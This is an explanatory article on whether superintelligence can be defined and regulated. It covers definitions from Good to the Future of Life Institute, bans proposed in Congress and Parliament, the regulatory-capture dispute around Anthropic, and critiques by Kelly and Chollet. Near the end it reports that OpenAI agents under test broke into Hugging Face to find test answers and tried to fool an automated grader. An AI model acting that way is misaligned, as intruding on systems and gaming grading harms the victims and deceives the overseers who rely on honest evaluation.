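# Is superintelligence too vague to govern? The charge of hype and the replies to it

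## What superintelligence means and what governments have been asked to do about it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. In October 2025, a large group of scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a prohibition on developing it, and members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have since introduced bills to ban it. Supporters of such measures fear that people could not control a system much more capable than themselves, and many think it could cause human extinction. Critics reply that the whole subject is hype, or that nobody could write a sensible law about it. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because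 the word has several definitions that do not all cover the same machines.

### Definitions from 1965 to 2025

Most accounts of superintelligence start with the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* paper). Good argued for building one, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early.

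Good argued that a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity would also surpass everyone at designing machines, since design is an intellectual activity. People would have designed the first such machine, so it could improve on their work and produce a machine better than itself, which could produce a better one again, until human intelligence lagged far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but thought Good had passed over the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

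Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. The argument gives a reason to think that a better machine could come next, but it does not fix how much better, or how long the work would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the rounds could slow down instead of exploding. (Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.)

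Recursive self-improvement is now the usual name for the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, has an entry for "seed AI", the first system in such a series, which might start out with quite modest abilities. The review also records a rival picture, "comprehensive AI services", in which many separate systems, rather than one machine rewriting its own code, take over more and more of the work of improving AI. Because recursive self-improvement is a way of doing research and superintelligence is a level of ability, a government could restrict either without restricting the other.

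The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its present meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind ranged from science to social skills and wisdom. The definition left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excluded companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

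Most later writers quote Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter, summarises the three forms Bostrom distinguishes. A speed superintelligence would do what a person does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller intellects working together, and would be strongest on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence would solve problems that people in practice cannot, much as people solve problems that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought any one of these could eventually lead to the others. In the short run, the distinction makes superintelligence harder to test for, because thousands of copies of a program, each no cleverer than a good engineer,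 might together form a superintelligence even if no single copy looked remarkable in a test.

The wording that matters most in current politics comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (dated 2026 on the institute's website), has a looser version, which requires a system to outperform all humans only at "most" cognitive tasks.

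| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any one person, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | "humans" | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | "significantly" |
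| Hardin, press release | all humans | most cognitive tasks | none given |

Good's comparison and Bostrom's first one set nearly the same standard. The machine has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best diplomat at diplomacy. The 2014 definition says only "humans", which is less clear, because a system can greatly exceed a typical adult at tax law and medicine and still do worse than a specialist in each. "All humans" rules out comparison with a typical adult but doesn't settle whether the machine must outperform each person individually or humanity working together. The second standard is much higher. Thousands of engineers produce airliners by drawing on decades of accumulated practice, and a machine that beat each of those engineers individually might still fall well short of the industry.

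On the range of tasks, the step from "essentially all" to "most" probably makes the biggest practical difference. An AI that outdoes everyone at science, programming and military planning but is poor at comforting a bereaved person could easily meet the press release's definition. It might well fail Bostrom's of 1998, which mentions social skills by name. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a critical review of Bostrom's book, offers a reason why such a gap might last. People can think far more than they can communicate, whereas computers can pass on results about as fast as they compute them. If human emotional intelligence grew out of that limit on communication, a machine without the limit might never reproduce it. This is speculative, but it illustrates how an extremely dangerous system could fail to meet a definition that demands superiority at everything.

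None of these definitions gives a number for how far AI must surpass people. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* includes one under which the AI might be as much smarter than people as people are than insects. The press release, read literally, requires only that AI outperform people, even if only slightly.

### How AGI and frontier models differ from superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a capable human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is also general, but it would far exceed human ability. A chess engine that beats the world champion is neither, because it only plays chess.

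In practice people blur the line between AGI and superintelligence, partly because the definitions overlap. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists about twenty definitions of AGI based on the tasks it can do, and several cover systems that equal *or exceed* human intelligence, which would include a superintelligence. Another well-known definition of AGI requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is more than matching them. Some authors use "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human by any amount, which falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Two forecasters who disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive may therefore partly be talking about different systems.

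There is also a substantive reason to treat AGI and superintelligence together, since the first might quickly lead to the second. An AI that matched capable people at most cognitive tasks could presumably do AI research, and its owners could run many copies of it. If recursive self-improvement works as Good expected, the interval between AGI and superintelligence would be short, and a government that waited for AGI before regulating superintelligence would have little time. The interval could be long if improvements get steadily harder to find.

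Unlike superintelligence, frontier models already exist, so officials can identify and test them. The term means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so today's models will no longer count as frontier models when better ones appear. Regulators can define the category by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, by comparison with other current models, or by a list of dangerous abilities. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that the comparative method could leave a gap in the law, since a model doesn't become less harmful when it falls behind the frontier.

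President Trump used the term in an unrelated sense in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". The term would then refer to the whole technology.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The institute launched its Statement on 22 October 2025, the same day Bloomberg Government published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). After a short preamble, the Statement consists of one sentence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until there is both a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

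Much of the attention went to the signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed from the American right. Other signatories include Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; former Irish president Mary Robinson; evangelical leaders; an adviser to the Pope; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and put the early count at over 50,000. The total on the Statement's site has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

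In a US opinion poll that the institute released at the same time, 64% of respondents said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to be everyone outside the 5%, which would include people with no firm opinion, so the 64% is a better measure of support for the Statement's first condition.

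The operative sentence of the text does not define superintelligence, and the description in the preamble is ambiguous in the ways already described. The signatories did not say which scientists count towards a consensus or who would certify that one exists. Nor did they say whose public has to agree (that of the country where the developer works, or of every country the system might affect) or how anyone would measure that agreement. They named no authority to impose the prohibition and no penalty for breaking it. They also did not specify when "development" begins, which might be with a training run or much earlier, with the research that makes the run possible.

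The signatories' comments in Hardin's press release suggest that they did not all have the same thing in mind. Russell said they were proposing not a ban, or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark said experts want to ban superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If his definition is right, there could never be a consensus that it can be built controllably, and the prohibition would be permanent, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's account. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, associated the companies' use of the word with systems that groom children and sell advertisements. These are complaints about products people already use.

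The Statement's declared aim was to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it would be unfair to judge it as a draft law. A text that specified who certifies a consensus would surely have lost some of those signatories. Because the text left such details open, the signatures show support for stopping something under some conditions, but very little about what a law should contain.

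### Bills, treaties and calls to slow down

Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have since proposed bans on superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban it permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'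 AI*. Researchers have also drafted treaties to ban superintelligence internationally.

Other proposals aim to slow or suspend development by agreement. In early 2026 the British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urged the UK to lead the search for an international moratorium. He noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would arrange a pause among themselves, and concluded that governments had to.

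### Three charges that critics run together

People who dismiss these proposals as "hype" may be making any of three complaints, and different evidence bears on each.

The distraction argument holds that time and political effort devoted to superintelligence take away from work on harms that AI already causes, such as unfair automated decisions or fraud. Someone can believe this and still think that superintelligence is well defined, and even that engineers will build it one day. The argument depends on how legislatures and regulators spend their time, and on whether concern about one problem reduces attention to the other or increases it.

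The charge of incoherence is that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of than every human, so "superintelligence" names no definite thing. The argument about emotional intelligence in *Machine Learning Futures 6* points in this direction. Critics who make this charge need not think that the subject draws attention away from present harms, and they may agree that some future AI systems will be very dangerous. They object to treating the danger as a matter of crossing a single general threshold.

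The charge of unworkability is about law. A rule has to tell developers what it forbids, preferably before they spend money on a training run. It also has to cover the systems lawmakers fear without covering ordinary software, and it has to be enforceable. A clear concept does not guarantee any of this. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The phrase was clear enough, but the Soviet Union developed a bombardment system whose weapons would travel through space without, strictly, going into orbit. Governments can also make policy without a clear concept. The same paper observes that they make environmental policy even though nobody has settled the boundaries of "the environment".

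So a researcher who fears superintelligence and expects it within a few years can consistently oppose the Sanders and Casar bill as badly drafted. A philosopher can find the concept hopeless and still support strict limits on particular dangerous abilities. A civil-rights lawyer can accept both the concept and the drafting, and object only that Congress should have dealt with something else first.

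## The case that superintelligence diverts regulators from present harms

The complaint that lawmakers should deal with present harms first is older than the bills to ban superintelligence. It took its current form in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. Some of the angriest replies came from researchers whose paper the letter cited.

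### The critics and the harms they name

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written that paper, a 2021 critique of large language models usually called "Stochastic Parrots". In a 2023 reply for the DAIR Institute, a research group Gebru founded, they agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it. But they objected that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and left out what AI companies were already doing to people. The harms they listed included exploiting workers, taking people's data to build products that enrich a few firms, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted a say for immigrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of AI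 systems.

The four still supported regulation. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do. Mitchell made the moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Other critics drew up similar lists that spring. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* added environmental harm, with an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, by a group of AI researchers in The Conversation, pointed to automated decisions in social media and the labour market. People who worry about present harms now also talk about fraud and children's use of chatbots.

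One case shows the kind of thing they mean. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had wrongly matched a security-camera image to an old driving-licence photograph of Williams, who is Black. The police held him overnight. To settle his lawsuit, they agreed in 2024 to stop making arrests on the strength of a face match alone. A rule like that is cheap, needs no theory of intelligence, and could have existed before the arrest. (Hardly anyone in Congress was talking about superintelligence in 2020, though, so its absence must have had some other cause.)

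*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes a June 2023 editorial in which the editors of the journal *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. In this debate an existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

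O'Shaughnessy (2023) made the most careful version of this case that September in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The essay's main point about policy was that governments have limited attention, which is true whether or not superintelligence is coming. O'Shaughnessy also doubted that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems, and thought that reliable ones might need breakthroughs that never come. Those doubts look weaker now. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

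Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna expanded the 2023 criticism into a book, *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who warn it will end the world are part of the same sales effort, because both exaggerate what the technology can do. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, concede that special laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary. But they object that such laws would not touch the markets for data, cloud computing and search that those companies depend on, which Congress never regulated.

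### How the diversion is supposed to happen

The simplest mechanism is a shortage of legislative time. O'Shaughnessy says that limited attention, resources and political capital often force policymakers to choose between present harms and future risks, though he grants that they could in theory handle both. He gives two examples from 2023. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence, and so did little to address products already on sale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licences for future systems when he testified to Congress. Both parties praised his candour, and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

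These examples show what the companies preferred to talk about, but they are weaker evidence that work on present harms suffered. The commitments were voluntary, so they took up no legislative time, and nobody knows whether Congress would have passed a privacy law if Altman had spent the hearing on privacy. Ramzanali and Lenhart give a better reason to care about the order in which Congress passes laws. They compare hurried fixes for frontier AI to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder. If they are right, passing a narrow law now would make a broader one harder to write later.

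Concern about superintelligence could also divert experts and money from present harms. O'Shaughnessy noted that many companies were laying off their "responsible AI" teams, which worked on reliability and economic risks, while their leaders discussed hypothetical systems. He also worried that once a government treats AI as a security matter, the discussion moves to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where the civil-society groups that know most about civil rights are absent. This is perhaps the most plausible part of the argument, because seats at a meeting are limited. It is less clear that the two causes compete for money, since a donor who gives to prevent human extinction would not necessarily have given to a legal-aid group instead.

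The third mechanism is advertising. A company that warns that its product might overpower humanity also tells customers and investors that the product is extraordinarily capable. DAIR complained in 2023 that such language inflates what automated systems can do and leads people to trust them uncritically. O'Shaughnessy quoted OpenAI's promise of "power beyond any technology yet created" and suggested that developers might come to believe their own marketing. By 2026 much more money was at stake. In September the media scholar David Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was warning about AI while preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

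The advertising theory explains why a company can issue a warning without losing customers, but it explains less well why a company would ask for a law that could block its product. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that playing up future risks would be a dangerous way to avoid regulation, since it would probably make the public and politicians want more of it. Evidence from share prices is also inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November 2026, the day its chief executive published a long warning, but they were also rebounding from a slide the week before, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

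### The regulatory capture charge

In the last mechanism, large companies seek rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. People arguing about AI call this regulatory capture, though the term strictly means that an agency has come to serve the industry it is supposed to police. The Washington Examiner columnist Timothy Carney thinks it is the wrong term. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he argues that companies have no need to capture rules they created, but he still calls the result robbery.

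The best-known proponent of this charge is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In October 2025, after Anthropic backed a California transparency law, Sacks accused it of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Sacks replied that he should go ahead, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission because they had the frontier to themselves, and that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, the simplest course was to agree not to build it.

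In November Amodei published an outline for a federal law on frontier models, and Sacks again called it regulatory capture. This time he argued that much of the cost of risk assessments and audits is fixed, so a company with one family of models and billions in revenue can absorb it, but a business running many small custom models cannot. He also attacked the threshold at which the duties would begin, which he said Anthropic was lobbying to set at 10^25 operations of training compute. That is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean article on Amodei's motives, quotes Sacks as saying that a startup that adapted a freely downloadable model of that size would "presumably" inherit all the duties.

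The word "presumably" matters because Congress could place the duties on the original developer, or exempt firms below a certain revenue. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in 2025 for thresholds that protect startups. Still, if 10^27 operations would cover the leading companies, anyone who proposes 10^25 should explain why the lower figure is needed. One possible reason, which VandeHei and Allen mention, is that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

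Amodei's defence starts from the argument that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, and that only a law binds them all. Sacks's reply in September assumed that two companies controlled the frontier. By the November essay, Google had released Gemini 4, which ranks above Claude and ChatGPT at coding in some assessments. OhmyNews therefore suspects that Amodei wants to hold back a rival that is catching up. Google's progress is also a reason why Anthropic and OpenAI could not slow the field by themselves.

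In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two of his positions fit poorly with the capture theory, because a company seeking protection through regulation would want the opposite. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and says that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. In September Sacks had accused the companies of seeking an approval process that would supersede product liability, which Amodei rejects here.

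The way to test the charge of regulatory capture is to read what a company's lobbyists give legislators, rather than an essay, and see whom the proposals would burden. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the draft put older proposals into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours strict rules for frontier models, thought the terms were bad and the explanation worse, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

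Critics have also asked who would check the companies. METR, a group that tests AI models and investigated an incident at OpenAI, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that the foundation's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank supervisors matter because serious government penalties stand behind them, and that the outside monitoring Amodei proposed in September had nothing comparable. Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei's motives, but Sacks wants the companies to slow down without new rules, while Karpf wants the government to regulate them properly.

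### The argument as premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as a short deduction. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

1. Public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation. It leads companies to frame the debate around future risks. It leads politicians to aim legislation at AI that may never exist.
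2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 must accept 3. Both premises are empirical, and the first is also causal. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while public worry about extinction was growing. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT explains both. They add that executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down risks. Their example of a politician is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, but one governor's decisions can't show how legislatures in general behave.

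They conclude that the argument's claims are largely unsupported. That seems fair for the first premise as they wrote it, but a critic doesn't need all four effects. One would be enough, if it were large. Some of their counterexamples are also thin. They answer the claim about corporate framing partly by noting that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model unacceptable. All this shows is that a company will talk about a present harm once it has become a scandal. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter. That is worth knowing, and it has no bearing on whether the paper's reasoning is sound.)

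The second premise assumes that attention to one problem comes at the expense of another. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who have both led Cambridge centres that study such risks, call it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their reply does not fully answer O'Shaughnessy, because a committee cannot add hearing days as easily as the public can take an interest in a new subject. Alarm about extinction may well make people more curious about AI's other dangers. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias and toxicity from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but look useless to someone worried about extinction.

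Even if 1 and 2 are true, the conclusion says only that a distraction exists. To get from there to "regulators should leave superintelligence alone", the argument needs another premise:

4. Neglecting present harms costs more than attention to superintelligence saves.

Premise 4 is partly a value judgement, since people disagree about how to weigh certain injury to some against a possible catastrophe for everyone. It is also partly a forecast of how likely that catastrophe is. The 2023 critics mostly made that forecast by calling the danger imaginary or speculative. The distraction argument therefore depends on whether superintelligence is a real danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten will reject the premise however much legislative time the subject takes up.

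Price and Connelly offer a rule: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest that the acceptable risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly 1 in 10 million. The number is only illustrative, because a rate per flight is not directly comparable to the risk of a technology that humanity develops once. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to drop the subject altogether, but it doesn't specify how much effort to give a risk that can't be ignored, which a committee needs to know to set its schedule.

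Even if Anthropic wins investors and a sheltered market by frightening people, its systems could still be dangerous. But a company's warning is weaker evidence when the company gains from being believed, so the case for danger has to rest mainly on measurements that outsiders can check and on people with less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 and said he had done so to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. Sacks's claims call for the same caution, since venture capitalists invest in the kind of startup he wants to protect, but his motive doesn't affect whether his arithmetic about fixed costs is correct.

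### Proposals to pursue both agendas

Several researchers have tried to end the dispute without taking a side. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. For example, a civil-rights lawyer could support compulsory outside testing of AI models to catch discrimination, while a researcher who fears extinction could support it to catch deception. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) asked both sides to assess a particular risk separately from the politics of risk, meaning who gains when people take it seriously. Much of the argument over Amodei's essays mixes assessment with politics.

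Others argue that the problems themselves overlap. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Price and Connelly, who cite earlier work on such connections by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, give the example of algorithms designed to keep people hooked on their devices. If these are damaging mental health on a large scale, they leave society less able to deal with every other threat. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a single expert agency to address both current and future risks by enforcing safety testing and transparency, promoting competition and protecting personal data.

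Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. In July 2026, according to The American Conservative, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, looking for test answers. They then tried to fool the automated grader. In 2023 this would have sounded like one of the hypothetical risks. It was also an ordinary computer intrusion with an identifiable victim, and a law on liability for what AI agents do would cover it without mentioning superintelligence.

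The overlap has limits, though. Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that human failings lie behind every serious AI risk, so correcting familiar failings would make separate work on superintelligence unnecessary. They reply that finding out which failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. Some policies also conflict. The DAIR authors want companies to publish the design of their models, but someone who fears a race to superintelligence might prefer to keep those designs secret. If governments required a licence to train advanced models, as Altman and others proposed in 2023, they might slow the most dangerous work but leave it to the handful of companies whose power the DAIR authors wanted to reduce.

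## The case that superintelligence is not a coherent thing to regulate

Even a legislature with time for both present and future harms would first need to know what it was regulating. Critics who call superintelligence incoherent think the term does not identify anything a law could regulate. They need not think that AI is weak or unimportant, and the best-known of them compare it to electricity.

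### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He objected that Bostrom and others treat intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, running from a small animal to a genius. If there were such a scale, somebody should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on it correctly, and nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expected AI systems to be similarly uneven, brilliant at some kinds of thinking and poor at others.

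Kelly also argued from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialised minds at their own specialities. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly may be right about the trade-offs, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, and it could do that in every field while coming second to some specialised program in each. His argument doesn't show that humans are near the limit of what one mind can do.

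The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar conclusion by a different argument that November, in an essay his website lists as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet held that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argued that most human intelligence is in our civilisation, outside anyone's head, and that our environment, not our brains, currently holds us back. If he was right, a much better brain would gain less than Good supposed.

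Chollet also mocked the idea of intelligence as a kind of superpower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that humans do seem to have a superpower from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. The second comparison helps Chollet, since people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017. The chimpanzee is a better example, because chimpanzees can live among people for years without learning to run a laboratory. Chollet's point doesn't favour humans over machines, because AI systems learn from the writings of the same civilisation and can use many of its tools.

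### Comparing field by field

Kelly's squirrel example shows that some minds can't be ranked overall, but it doesn't follow that none can. If mind A is better than mind B in some fields and worse in others, we can't say which is smarter until we decide how much each field matters. But if A is better in every field, it comes out ahead however the fields are weighted. Bostrom's 1998 definition makes this second kind of comparison by requiring superiority in "practically every field", so it doesn't need a single scale of intelligence.

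*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also reads Good's definition domain by domain. On that reading, denying that superintelligence is possible means claiming that people will always be better than machines in enough fields to balance the machines' strengths. The paper points out that this claim gets harder to defend with each field in which machines overtake people.

Kelly wrote that no one entity will do everything we do better. This is a forecast, so it must have a meaning, and it could turn out to be false. In that case there would be an entity smarter than humans in the sense he called meaningless. His list of possible minds also includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still, and this is more or less Good's intelligence explosion.

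The comparison does require some judgement. Deciding whether a machine "far" surpasses people requires a way to measure the gap in each field, which is easy in chess but hard in diplomacy. Bostrom's later wording, "virtually all domains of interest", allows unspecified exceptions. Someone also has to choose the list of fields. If it had fifty branches of mathematics and one entry for looking after people, a machine that was useless at looking after people could still count as superhuman in virtually everything.

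### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to avoid any such list. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses an action on the basis of everything that has happened so far, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
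- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

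One of their environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The formula multiplies the agent's expected winnings in this game by a weight, does the same for every other environment, and adds up the results.

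The weights favour simple environments. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

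Nobody can compute the score exactly. To be sure that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never finish, and no general method can tell which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the true value, but there is no reliable way to tell how close it has come.

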